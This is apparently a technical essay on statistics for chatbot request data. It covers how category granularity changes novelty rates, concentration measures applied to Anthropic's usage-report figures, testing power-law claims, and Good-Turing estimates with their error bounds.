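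| Similarity threshold | Categories | Largest category | Singletons (f1) | Estimated novelty rate (f1/n) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 7,400 | 2% | 6,300 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 3,000 | 9% | 2,100 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 500 | 41% | 240 | 2.4% |

One request is for a gravestone inscription for an uncle who was a sailor. At a similarity threshold of 0.9, it has a category to itself. At 0.8, it joins four other gravestone inscriptions. At 0.7, the inscriptions join obituaries and eulogies, the eulogies link to wedding speeches, and all of them end up in one very large category of personal writing.

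Lowering the threshold merges categories, which can remove singletons but never create them, because a merged category has at least two requests. The novelty rate, f1/n, is 100% if every request is its own category and 0% if all requests are in one category. By changing the threshold, an analyst can get a rate anywhere from very high to very low from the same data. K-means doesn't follow this rule exactly, because the clusters at a smaller k aren't merged versions of the clusters at a larger k.

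Each of the three rows is a valid estimate of how often a request will be new at that granularity, and the data may give no reason to prefer one. Anthropic describes conversations as a continuous space of types without well-separated clusters. If so, there is no natural number of categories, and the right granularity depends on what the estimate is for. Checking whether rules cover the traffic, for example, requires categories in which the same rule settles every request, and no similarity threshold guarantees that. An analyst can also estimate novelty directly from the distances between requests, without clusters, but must still decide what distance counts as new.

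### Granularity in a study of prompt fragments

Research on writing better prompts has measured this effect on real data. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) study how well one language model can convey a concept to another in words. To find the best possible prompt for a task, they collect "units", short fragments of instructions, such as "no filler words", that can change how a model behaves. They also want to know how many units they have yet to find, so they treat each distinct unit as a species and calculate f1/n.

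For each of five benchmarks, the study drew three separate batches of 60 units. It counted two units as the same if their word overlap reached a threshold. Word overlap is the number of distinct words the two units share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in at least one of them. For example, "Give a short answer" and "Keep the answer short" share two of six words, so their overlap is 0.33. They count as different at a threshold of 0.5 and as the same at 0.25.

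With granularity set to 0.5, almost every unit was its own category, f1/n stayed near 1, and the number of units looked unlimited. At 0.25, the estimated totals for the same units were bounded and much smaller. They were about 191 for HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, and about 550 for IFBench, which tests how well models follow instructions. Spangher and colleagues conclude that whether the space of units saturates depends on the granularity, not the task.

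The first half of that conclusion is convincing because only the threshold changed, but the second half is overstated. At the same threshold of 0.25, HoVer's units ran out fastest and IFBench's remained the most open, so the task clearly matters when the granularity is fixed.

The totals are rough. The estimate for a third benchmark, HotpotQA, was 337, but it ranged from 159 to 498 when the team left out one batch at a time, and it rose to 1,061 when a stronger model proposed the units. The formula behind these totals also gives a finite number for any sample, even one made up entirely of singletons, so a finite total doesn't by itself indicate saturation, and a falling f1/n is better evidence. Word overlap misses paraphrases, which inflates f1, so Spangher and colleagues treat their novelty curves as upper bounds.

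These units are fragments of instructions collected to improve a model's score on a benchmark, not user requests, so neither 191 nor 550 can be used to estimate how many kinds of request a chatbot receives. For user requests too, a claim that they are inexhaustible, or nearly exhausted, means little without the rule for when two requests count as the same.

### Testing the sorting with planted categories

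Since Clio's test left rare topics unmeasured, an analyst who wants to rely on f1 needs a test with small categories in it. The simplest way is to add requests whose categories are known and see whether the software recovers them. This plan for 1,000 planted requests gives each size of category the same number of requests:

| Requests per category | Categories | Requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
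| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 |

1. **Write the requests.** Different people should write the members of a category, so that shared wording doesn't hold it together. Some requests should use the same template for different tasks. Model-written requests are cheaper but may be unrealistic. Anthropic suspects that part of Clio's drop from 94% to 84% on harmful topics came from Claude's evasiveness when it generated the test data.
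2. **Mix them into the real sample.** The planted topics must not already occur in it, so someone has to search for each one and read the closest matches. The test should use the full sample, because chaining gets worse as the number of requests grows.
3. **Run every step.** This includes the summaries, if there are any. The software must not receive the planted categories or their number.
4. **Score each size separately.** For singletons, count how many are still alone at the end. For larger categories, count how many pairs from the same category stayed together, and how many planted requests ended up with requests of another kind.
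5. **Repeat with other settings.** Three embedding models, three thresholds and two choices of text (the whole prompt and the request content) make 18 runs.

Scoring needs to check individual requests, because errors can cancel out in the totals. If the software merges 80 of the 200 planted singletons into other categories and splits 80 requests off from larger categories, it still reports the correct total of 200 singletons among the planted requests, but 40% of those singletons are false.

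A threshold of 0.7 can be strict for one embedding model and loose for another, so the analyst needs to match the thresholds before comparing models. One way is to set each model's threshold so that it links a fixed proportion, such as 90%, of the planted pairs from the same category. The analyst can use that threshold as the middle of three settings, with one stricter and one looser.

Repeating the analysis should be affordable. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that a Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, of which $45 went on the summaries. An analyst can reuse the summaries when only the embedding model or the threshold changes.

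The analyst should then publish the novelty rate, f1/n, for every run and the share of planted singletons that the run recovered. If the runs that recover most of them give novelty rates between 18% and 24%, the estimate is fairly robust for categories like the planted ones. If the rates from those runs range from 3% to 60%, the analyst has no single novelty rate to report. A comparison between two services may still be sound if the same service has the higher rate in every one of those runs. The two samples should be the same size, because f1/n usually falls as a sample grows.

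## Measuring concentration and testing for a power law

After sorting requests into categories, an analyst can describe how unevenly the requests are spread across them. Several measures do this, and splitting a category or counting unused ones affects them differently. Saying that the requests follow a power law is a stronger claim, because it means that a single formula gives every category's share from its popularity rank. An analyst who knows the common categories could then calculate how much traffic the rare ones hold.

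### Four measures of concentration

The *top-k share* is the combined share of the k most common categories. It is easy to understand, but it ignores everything below rank k.

The *Lorenz curve* uses every category. The analyst orders the categories from rarest to most common and plots the cumulative percentage of requests against the cumulative percentage of categories. In the invented sample of 20 requests, the five singletons are 56% of the nine categories and hold 25% of the requests, so the curve passes through that point. If all categories were equally common, the curve would be a straight diagonal.

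The *Gini coefficient* is twice the area between the diagonal and the Lorenz curve. It is 0 when all categories are equally common and close to 1 when one of many categories holds nearly everything. For K categories with counts x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ x_K that add up to n,

G = 2(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + K·x_K) / (K·n) − (K + 1)/K

For the 20 requests the bracket adds up to 134, so G = 268/180 − 10/9, or about 0.38.

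The *effective number of categories* is e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p is the Shannon entropy, p is a category's share of the requests, and the sum runs over all categories. It is the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy. The 20 requests have an entropy of 1.95 and an effective number of 7.0, so their nine categories are about as varied as seven equally common ones.

The next table gives these measures for the 20 requests in three versions. In the second, the analyst splits the bug fixes by programming language. In the third, the nine categories belong to a fixed list of 20 categories, and none of the requests fall into the other 11.

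| | Nine categories | Bugs split by language | Fixed list of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest category | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Three largest | 65% | 50% | 65% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| Effective number | 7.0 | 9.5 | 7.0 |

Finer categories cannot raise the top-k share or lower the effective number. The Gini coefficient is less predictable. Splitting the largest category lowered it here, but splitting every category in half would leave it unchanged, even though that would halve the largest category's share and double the effective number.

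Unused categories affect only the Gini coefficient and the Lorenz curve. If a fraction u of the listed categories received any requests, and G is the coefficient for those alone, the coefficient for the whole list is 1 − u(1 − G). A Gini coefficient therefore means little unless the analyst also gives the number of categories and says whether unused ones count. Statements about "the bottom 80% of categories" need the same information, because those categories hold no requests if only a fifth of the list was used.

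Rare categories also affect some measures more than others. At both service A and service B from the first section, 80% of requests are for help with code, and the services differ only in how many categories share the other 20%.

| | Service A | Service B | Service B with a finer tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Categories | 5 | 201 | 2,001 |
| Largest category | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
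| Effective number | 2.2 | 4.8 | 7.5 |

The Gini coefficient barely changes between 201 and 2,001 categories, while the effective number rises by more than half. The effective number is therefore better for studying the tail, but small samples usually underestimate it because categories missing from the sample add nothing to the estimated entropy.

### The same API records at three levels of detail

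In real traffic, measured concentration depends a lot on how broad the categories are. Appel and colleagues studied a million API records for the September 2025 edition of Anthropic's usage reports. The ten most common O*NET tasks account for 28% of the records, while the ten largest of the broadest clusters that the software built from the requests themselves account for about 44%. The largest occupational group, computer and mathematical work, accounts for 44% on its own.

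The O*NET list also contains two versions of the task of modifying existing software to correct errors. In August 2025 they accounted for 3.8% and 2.7% of Claude.ai conversations, compared with 2.5% and 4.8% in an earlier sample. The classifier may have assigned similar conversations to different versions in the two samples, since people's habits probably did not change in this way. Merging the two versions would create a task with 6.5% of the August conversations and make the traffic look more concentrated.

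### Anthropic's top-ten task shares

Anthropic has tracked the share of its ten most common O*NET tasks over several editions. The API figures start in August 2025.

| Share of the ten most common tasks | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude.ai | 21% | 23% | 24% | 19% |
| API | – | 28% | 32% | 33% |

The first three Claude.ai figures come from the January 2026 edition, in which Anthropic (2026) called the consumer service "modestly more concentrated" than a year earlier. Anthropic (2026) reported the drop to 19% in the March 2026 edition. The drop reversed all of the small earlier rise, so the four figures do not show a lasting trend on Claude.ai. On the API, concentration rose in both intervals, but by only one percentage point in the second, when agent software was splitting coding jobs into many smaller calls.

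The drop on Claude.ai has several likely causes. Coding moved to the API, and coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. A top-ten share can therefore change because different people are using the service, even if nobody's habits have changed.

Sampling error cannot plausibly explain these movements. With a million independent conversations, the margin of error on a share of 23% is less than 0.1 percentage points, and having several conversations from some users would not widen it to a whole point. Changes in the classifier are a more serious concern for the small movements. Appel and colleagues sorted the August 2025 data with a newer Claude model than Anthropic had used for the March 2025 edition, which they say makes it harder to compare directly how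 people work with Claude. The same caution seems sensible for comparisons of tasks.

The top-ten share also does not always follow the share of coding. Between August and November 2025, computer and mathematical tasks fell from about 36% to 34% of Claude.ai conversations, while the top-ten share rose by one percentage point.

A service can look more varied simply because it serves more kinds of people. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, the ten most common tasks made up 20.7% of usage among people who had signed up at least six months earlier and 22.2% among newer users, but only 19% among everyone together. The ten most common tasks overall can't make up more of a group's usage than that group's own top ten does, so combining groups with different favourites lowers the top-ten share.

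Later figures are not comparable. Anthropic (2026) switched to continuous sampling for the June 2026 edition, and the main text does not give a top-ten share of tasks. Instead, it sorts conversations into more than 30 types by what Claude produced. Explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%) make up 43% of conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks. With so few types, one would expect a figure much higher than 19%. In mid-November, Anthropic's page for the series still listed June 26, 2026 as the date of its last update.

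### The September 2025 power law

The September 2025 edition has the most detailed analysis of concentration in the series. The least common 80% of tasks account for 12.7% of usage on Claude.ai and 10.5% on the API. Appel and colleagues give Gini coefficients of 0.84 for Claude.ai and 0.86 for the API in their text, but 0.822 and 0.842 in their chart of the Lorenz curves. They do not explain the difference. The two calculations may have used different sets of tasks. For example, adding unused tasks until they made up about a tenth of the list would raise 0.822 to 0.84. Both pairs of coefficients show slightly more concentrated usage on the API, but a comparison with another service would first require recomputing them from the published data.

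Appel and colleagues also describe usage on both services as following "remarkably similar power law distributions". A power law for categories has the form

share = C × rank^(−s)

where s is the Zipf exponent and C is the share of the most common category. When s = 1, the relation is called Zipf's law, and the second category is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into a straight line, which is why people look for power laws on charts with logarithmic axes.

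For the tasks with at least 0.1% of Claude.ai usage, Appel and colleagues fitted this line, with shares in per cent:

ln(rank) = 2.53 − 1.13 × ln(share)

Since the rank is on the left, 1.13 is the inverse of the Zipf exponent. Solving for the share gives

share = 9.4% × rank^(−0.885)

so s is about 0.885, a little flatter than Zipf's law. The API line has a slope of −1.11, which makes s about 0.90. These conversions treat the points as if they lay exactly on the line. Regressing log share on log rank instead would give a slightly smaller exponent, because the two slopes multiply to R² (the proportion of variance that the line explains) and not to 1. With an R² of 0.95, for example, s for Claude.ai would be 0.84.

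We can use the formula to check the line against the other published numbers. Setting the share to 0.1% gives a rank of about 170, so the Claude.ai fit covers roughly 170 tasks. The shares on the line from rank 1 to rank 170 add up to 71% of usage.

| | Claude.ai | API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zipf exponent s | 0.885 | 0.90 |
| Tasks above 0.1% of usage, on the line | 170 | 160 |
| Combined share of those tasks, on the line | 71% | 69% |
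| Share of the top ten, on the line | 31% | 31% |
| Share of the top ten, as measured | 23% | 28% |
| Rank at which the line has used up 100% of usage | 810 | 970 |

The line overestimates the share of the ten most common Claude.ai tasks, giving them 31% of usage when Anthropic measured 23%. If the line is right for ranks 11 to 170, the top 170 tasks account for about 63% of usage, not 71%.

The line fails more clearly among the rare tasks. Extending it to them would bring the tasks' combined share of Claude.ai usage to 100% near rank 800 and 129% at rank 3,000, but Anthropic found more than 3,000 tasks in its November 2025 sample. Using the measured 23% for the top ten tasks only moves the point where the total reaches 100% to about rank 1,170.

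Data from August itself also support this for the API. A separate chart in the same chapter covers 2,054 API tasks. If the Lorenz curve covers the same tasks, the bottom 80% are 1,643 tasks, which account for 10.5% of usage. They would account for about 30% if their shares followed the line, so the shares of rare tasks must fall much faster than the line does.

The power law had to end or bend somewhere, because when s is 1 or less, the sum of the shares grows without limit as more ranks are added. The fitted line is a fair summary of moderately common tasks, but an analyst can't use it to estimate how much traffic the rare ones hold, which is what matters for novelty.

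Appel and colleagues also conclude from the similarity of the two services that a common process may match AI capabilities to economic tasks. That could be true, but they sorted both samples into the same list of tasks with the same methods. If the list describes programming with a few broad entries and other work with many narrow ones, both services will look similarly concentrated whatever their customers want. Repeating the comparison with clusters built from the requests would help separate the two explanations.

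### From ranks to sizes

Statisticians usually state power laws in terms of size instead of rank. In this form, the proportion of categories with x requests is proportional to x^(−α). The exponents s and α describe the same pattern, but they are different numbers.

The link between them is that a category's rank equals the number of categories at least as large as it is. Petersen (2016), in *On the Estimation and Use of Statistical Modelling in Information Retrieval*, notes for this reason that a chart of ranks is a cumulative chart of sizes. If share is proportional to rank^(−s), then rank is proportional to share^(−1/s), and so is the proportion of categories that are at least that large. Under a power law with exponent α, the same proportion falls as x^(−(α − 1)). The two exponents of x must be equal, which gives

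α = 1 + 1/s

Zipf's law (s = 1) therefore corresponds to α = 2, and the Claude.ai line to α = 2.13. Concentration rises with s and falls with α. Confusing the two exponents leads to large errors. For example, if 2.13 were a rank exponent, the most common category would hold about 65% of all requests.

"Tail" also has two meanings. In writing about size distributions, the tail contains the largest categories, because they are at the far end of the size axis. In writing about requests, a heavy tail means many rare categories. A power law reported "in the tail" usually describes the common categories.

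### Why a straight line is weak evidence

Several features of a rank chart make almost any uneven data look straight. Sorting by rank forces the points to descend, so they never scatter up and down. Logarithms shrink the gaps at the top, where the difference between 31% and 23% is hardly visible. The Claude.ai fit also covers a short range, from 0.1% to several per cent, and many curves are nearly straight over a less than hundredfold difference.

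Petersen shows that other distributions, including the lognormal and the Weibull, can also look like straight lines on these charts. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, which can happen when many independent factors multiply together. In one example, earlier researchers had reported a power law in the number of citations scientific papers receive, but a lognormal fit the data more closely when judged by eye.

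A lognormal also fits the Claude.ai figures surprisingly well. Its unevenness depends only on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithms. The bottom 80% of tasks hold 12.7% of usage, which implies a σ of about 1.98. The other figures can then be predicted from this σ and a total of 3,000 tasks, roughly the number Anthropic saw in November.

| Claude.ai, August 2025 | Measured | Straight line | Lognormal |
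| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-ten share | 23% | 31% | about 22% |
| Share of the bottom 80% of tasks | 12.7% | none possible (total exceeds 100%) | 12.7% (used for the fit) |
| Gini coefficient | 0.82 or 0.84 | none possible | 0.84 |
| Tasks above 0.1% of usage | not given | 170 | about 180 |

If the tasks followed this lognormal, a straight line fitted to the 180 or so most common ones would have an R² above 0.99, and most people would take the chart for a power law. The line's slope would be about −1.26, somewhat steeper than the −1.13 that Appel and colleagues found, so the lognormal isn't an exact description either. But the lognormal bends away from a straight line at both ends, as the measured data do, and its shares add up to 100%. On the API, the same calculation with 2,054 tasks gives a top-ten share of about 29%, compared with 28% measured and 31% from the straight line.

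Under this lognormal, the effective number of tasks on Claude.ai would be about 420. This figure is rough, but it summarises the service better than either "over 3,000 tasks" or "ten tasks hold 23%".

Fitting the line by least squares is another problem, because the results of fitting a line to log-transformed data "can be grossly erroneous", according to *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) measured the errors by generating 10,000 values from a power law with an α of 2.5 and trying to recover α from them.

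| Method | Estimate for whole numbers | Estimate for continuous values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line through a histogram | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 1.39 ± 0.05 |
| Line through ranks | 2.570 ± 0.006 | 2.4869 ± 0.0003 |
| Maximum likelihood, whole-number version | 2.49 ± 0.02 | 2.19 ± 0.01 |
| Maximum likelihood, continuous version | 4.46 ± 0.03 | 2.50 ± 0.02 |

Fitting a line through ranks, as Appel and colleagues did, works much better than fitting one through a histogram. Its estimates are close to 2.5, but the stated errors are far too small because neighbouring points on a cumulative chart are not independent. The estimate for whole numbers misses the true value by about 12 times its stated error. An analyst who trusted those errors would find differences between services that don't exist.

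### Testing for a power law step by step

Clauset and colleagues describe a procedure that avoids these problems and can also reject the power law. For requests, the data are the category counts, so a category with 40 requests contributes one value, 40.

**1. Choosing the cutoff.** Few real distributions follow a power law over their whole range, so the analyst looks for the smallest count, x_min, above which one fits. For each candidate cutoff, the analyst discards the categories with smaller counts, fits α to the rest, and measures the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fitted power law. The analyst then chooses the candidate with the smallest distance.

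**2. Fit α by maximum likelihood.** This means finding the α under which the observed counts are most probable. For whole numbers, a good approximation when x_min is at least about 6 is

α ≈ 1 + m / Σ ln(xᵢ / (x_min − ½))

where m is the number of categories at or above the cutoff and the sum runs over those categories. The standard error is about (α − 1)/√m. Suppose ten categories have 10, 11, 13, 15, 18, 22, 30, 45, 90 and 250 requests, and the cutoff is 10. The logarithms add up to 10.67, so α is about 1.94, with a standard error of 0.30. Leaving out the ½ treats the counts as continuous, which is the mistake behind the 4.46 in the table above.

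**3. Test the fit by simulation.** The analyst draws many artificial datasets from the fitted distribution, repeats the first two steps on each, and records the gap. The p-value is the proportion of artificial datasets with a larger gap than the real dataset. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less, and otherwise call it plausible. Each artificial dataset needs its own fit because fitting makes the gap smaller. Ordinary tables for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test are valid only when α was not estimated from the data, so using them here would accept too many bad fits. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* provides a corrected table that can be used instead of simulation.

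**4. Comparison with other distributions.** A power law can pass the simulation test and still fit worse than an alternative. The analyst fits each alternative to the same categories above the same cutoff. For each category, the analyst subtracts the log probability under the alternative from the log probability under the power law, then adds up the differences. A total significantly above zero favours the power law, and one significantly below zero favours the alternative. Otherwise the data do not decide between them.

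The alternatives should include a lognormal, for the reasons above, and a truncated power law, in which the proportion of categories with x requests falls as x^(−α) × e^(−λx). The second factor makes very large categories rarer than under a plain power law, which might account for the smaller than expected top ten on Claude.ai. The truncated power law becomes the plain one when λ = 0, so it always fits at least as well, and the analyst has to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. Petersen uses a standard likelihood-ratio test for such nested pairs, where one distribution is a special case of the other, and a test by the economist Quang Vuong for pairs that are not nested, such as the power law and the lognormal.

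Appel and colleagues report neither a goodness-of-fit test nor a comparison with another distribution. Anyone could run both on the task shares that Anthropic publishes. The privacy floor would not affect the tasks that Appel and colleagues fitted, because a share of 0.1% in a sample of a million is 1,000 conversations, far above the floor.

Such a test would be limited by its sample size, which is the number of task categories (170) rather than the number of conversations (a million). With 170 tasks, the formula in step 2 gives α a standard error of about 0.09. The range within two standard errors of 2.13 corresponds to Zipf exponents between 0.77 and 1.04, which includes the exponent of 1 in Zipf's law. The difference between the Claude.ai and API slopes, 1.13 and 1.11, is far too small to be meaningful.

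Petersen has two main objections to the procedure. One is that tests like the one in step 3 can reject a formula but can't confirm it, and in a large enough dataset they will reject any simple formula because of tiny deviations. This is a problem for Petersen's data, which include word frequencies in large collections of text. The opposite problem is more likely for categories of requests. With only 170 tasks, several distributions may pass the test, and the comparison may not show which one fits best.

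The other objection is that choosing a cutoff throws away too much data. Petersen found that it discarded between 81.2% and 94.4% of the data in Clauset and colleagues' datasets, and 99.99% in a set of search-query lengths. Petersen therefore skips the cutoff, fits many distributions to all the data, and picks the one that wins the most pairwise comparisons.

For requests, the cutoff matters less than those percentages suggest if the aim is to describe most of the traffic. Keeping 170 of 3,000 tasks discards 94% of the tasks but only about a third of the usage. The cutoff is a much bigger problem for a study of novelty, because the discarded tasks are the rare ones. Even if the common categories passed every test, that would not justify using the same exponent for categories below the cutoff, for instance to predict how quickly new ones will appear.

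### A single exponent for 65,026 scholarly concepts

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), a study of what language models remember, measured how unevenly scholarly writing covers different concepts. It used 65,026 concepts from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, and estimated a Zipf exponent of 1.23 by linear regression (95% interval 1.18 to 1.30) and 1.24 by maximum likelihood.

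The close agreement between the two methods does not show that the data follow a power law, because both methods assume one and look for the best exponent. Clauset and colleagues warn that a maximum-likelihood fit does not reveal when a power law is the wrong model. Smith and colleagues then fitted the exponent within a window that moved along the ranks, and it rose from about 1.0 for broad fields to between 3 and 4 for niche topics.

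With an exponent of 1, a concept ten times further down the ranking is a tenth as common. With 1.23 it is about a seventeenth as common, and with 3.5 about one three-thousandth. The overall exponent of 1.23 is close to the value for broad fields, and using it would greatly overstate how common the niche topics are.

Smith and colleagues use the exponent, s, to set a reference value of 1/(2s), or about 0.41, for how fast recall should improve as models grow. The value would be 0.50 with an exponent of 1 and 0.14 with an exponent of 3.5, so it depends heavily on which part of the ranking matters.

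The figure of 1.23 describes concepts in research papers, so it doesn't measure how concentrated requests to a chatbot are. But the curve steepens towards the rare end, as the Claude.ai and API shares do. Anyone with category counts can easily check for this by fitting an exponent in a moving window. If the exponent changes steadily along the ranks, the data do not follow a single power law.

### The exponent of 1.2 in a caching paper

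Some published exponents for requests were not measured from requests. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that stores a model's answers and reuses them for similar questions. How much such a cache saves depends on how often the same questions recur, so concentration matters to its design. The paper states that questions about code and documentation follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.2, that the top 10% of them make up 45% of traffic, and that conversational questions are spread evenly.

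Wang and colleagues don't describe any dataset or fit that supports their exponent of 1.2. They cite a 1999 paper on caching web pages and a 2006 paper on generating queries to test databases, so the exponent is an assumption borrowed from other kinds of traffic.

The two figures for code questions, a rank exponent of 1.2 and a 45% share of traffic for the top 10% of questions, are also inconsistent. If 1,000 distinct questions followed a power law with an exponent of 1.2, the top 10% would make up about 83% of traffic, and more with a larger number of questions. For the share to be only 45%, there would have to be fewer than 20 distinct questions, or the exponent would have to be closer to 0.7. If the exponent is closer to 0.7, a cache designed for 1.2 would find far fewer repeated questions than its designers expected.

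## Estimating the chance that the next request is of a new kind

An analyst can estimate the novelty rate without fitting a power law or any other curve to the rare categories. The Good-Turing estimate, f1/n, is the number of singletons divided by the sample size. Alan Turing came up with it while working on the Enigma code during the Second World War. His colleague Good (1953) published it in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* and gave Turing much of the credit. Turing had a simple argument for why it works, but Good later forgot the details, according to Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025) in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*. Statisticians have since found other arguments, including one that takes only a few lines.

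### Leaving out one request at a time

To estimate the chance that the next request will be of a new kind, an analyst can treat each of the n requests in a sample as if it had just arrived and check whether any of the other n − 1 belongs to the same category. The share of requests with no match is the estimate.

Only singletons have no match, because any larger category still has a member after one is removed. In the invented sample of 20, removing a bug fix leaves five others and removing a translation leaves one, but removing the gravestone inscription leaves no others of its kind. Five of the 20 requests have no match, or 25%, which equals f1/n.

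The same argument gives the average of the estimate over many samples. A request belongs to a category with share p with probability p, and that category is absent from the other n − 1 requests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected value of f1/n is therefore

Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

with the sum running over all categories. This is exactly the expected novelty rate for a sample of n − 1 requests. The estimate is slightly too high on average, because a sample with one more request leaves slightly less unseen. According to Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, the average excess is the expected combined share of the singletons divided by n, so it can't be more than 1/n.

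### A sample of 10,000 requests

Suppose an analyst has sorted 10,000 requests and found f1 = 1,800, f2 = 500, f3 = 230, f4 = 130 and f5 = 85. The estimated novelty rate is 1,800/10,000, or 18%.

Leaving out one request also shows how often the next request will belong to a category that is already in the sample but rare. If a category has r + 1 requests, removing one of them leaves r. There are (r + 1) × f(r+1) requests in categories of that size, so the estimated chance that the next request belongs to a category seen exactly r times is

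(r + 1) × f(r+1) / n

With r = 0 this is the Good-Turing estimate of the novelty rate.

| Times seen (r) | Categories | Share of the sample | Estimated chance for the next request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | unknown | 0% | 18% |
| 1 | 1,800 | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 500 | 10% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 230 | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 130 | 5.2% | 4.25% |
| 5 or more | 85 seen five times, others more often | 59.9% | 55.65% |

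Categories that appear only once make up 18% of the sample, but the next request has only about a 10% chance of belonging to one of them. Many rare categories are in the sample by luck, so their shares of the sample overstate their shares of the traffic. Each of these 1,800 categories makes up 1 in 10,000 requests in the sample, but their average share of the traffic is about 10% divided by 1,800, or 1 in 18,000. Dividing the same 10% by the sample size of 10,000 gives the bias in the estimated chance that the next request is of a new kind, which is about 0.001 percentage points and negligible.

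The formula for r above zero works badly in small samples. In the 20 invented requests, one category has six requests and none has five. The formula therefore gives a 30% chance that the next request belongs to a category seen five times, although no such category exists, and a zero chance that it is a request to reword an email, although four of the 20 were. Good recommends smoothing the numbers f1, f2, f3 and so on before using them, for instance by drawing a curve through them.

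Good also describes what sensible values look like. Dividing the chance for each row by the number of categories in it, then multiplying by n, gives the expected number of requests per category in a new sample of the same size. For categories seen one, two, three and four times, the results are 0.56, 1.38, 2.26 and 3.27, which rise steadily, as they should. If they varied erratically, either the counts would be too small to use without smoothing, or something in the data, such as scripts that send every request twice, would be distorting them.

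### How large the error can be

The novelty rate depends on which requests are in the sample, so a second sample of 10,000 would have a slightly different rate. A margin of error for the estimate f1/n describes how far it may be from the rate for the sample used to compute it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, quote a bound on this distance. They use singletons for a different purpose, namely to estimate how many facts a model will get wrong because its training data contain them only once or not at all, but the statistics are the same. With a probability of at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

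1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

For 95% confidence, γ is 0.05. With n = 10,000 the bound is 0.0001 + 2.42 × 0.0209, or 5.1 percentage points, so the novelty rate is between about 13% and 23%.

Other results limit the mean-square error, the average of the squared error over many samples. Its square root gives the typical size of the error. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, use a general theorem about leaving out observations to prove that the mean-square error is at most 5/(n − 2). They credit a sharper bound of 1/n to the statistician Herbert Robbins. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, calculate that in large samples the worst case lies between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. The lower figure comes from a service with about 1.17n equally common categories, which is very unlike real traffic.

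Rajaraman and colleagues also show that no estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error below 0.25/n in large samples. When n is 10,000, a better formula could therefore reduce the typical error in the worst case from about 0.8 percentage points to 0.5 at best.

All of these bounds have to hold for the least favourable traffic. Chang and colleagues instead calculate an interval from the singletons and the categories seen twice:

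f1/n ± 1.96 × √(f1 + 2 × f2) / n

For the 10,000 requests, the square root is 52.9 and the margin is 1.0 percentage point, so the interval runs from 17% to 19%. This interval is a large-sample approximation, not a guarantee. A formula by Rajaraman and colleagues, which also uses f1 and f2, gives nearly the same answer, with a typical error of 0.50 percentage points.

The next table expresses each mean-square bound as a 95% margin so that readers can compare the results. The margins come from Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that an error exceeds 4.5 times its root-mean-square size at most 5% of the time.

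| Method, with n = 10,000 | Typical error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatterjee and colleagues, 5/(n − 2) | 2.2 | 10 |
| Robbins, 1/n | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, 0.618/n | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Bound quoted by Kalai and colleagues | – | 5.1 |
| Interval from f1 and f2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The worst-case margins are usually far too cautious. When Chang and colleagues simulated samples from known distributions, intervals based on bounds of this type contained the true rate almost 100% of the time instead of the intended 95%, and some ran from 0% to 100%. The earliest such bound, from 2000, gives a margin of 79 points for this example. The interval based on f1 and f2 was accurate in most of the simulations with many singletons, but could miss the true rate too often when there were only a few. With 1,800 singletons, ±1 point is a reasonable margin to publish. Someone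 who wants a margin that holds whatever the traffic looks like can also report the ±5 points.

### What the estimate assumes

None of these bounds assumes a power law. Good describes the method as "assuming virtually nothing about the underlying population", and Chatterjee and colleagues point out that heavy tails are not in themselves an obstacle. So f1/n isn't affected by the doubts about whether tasks on Claude.ai follow a power law, a lognormal or some other distribution.

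The bounds assume that the requests are independent draws from one distribution and that the categories are fixed. If either assumption fails, the true error can be much larger than any margin in the table. For example, if everyone sent each request twice, the estimate would be 0%.

An analyst who knows which requests came from the same person can partly correct this by leaving out one user at a time instead of one request. A request then counts as new if no other user in the sample made the same kind of request. Suppose 2,500 users sent four requests each, and 500 categories were seen twice. Suppose also that 300 of those 500 categories came from a single user each, and that no larger category did. The 600 requests in those 300 categories now count as new along with the 1,800 singletons, so the estimate rises from 18% to 24%. This is the better estimate for a request from someone outside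 the sample. Its margin of error depends more on the number of users than on the number of requests.

Fixed categories have boundaries that do not depend on the sample. K-means clusters are not fixed because their centres are calculated from the requests, so removing one request can move others into different clusters. An analyst can build the categories from one set of requests and count singletons in another, but then needs a rule for requests that fit none of the categories.

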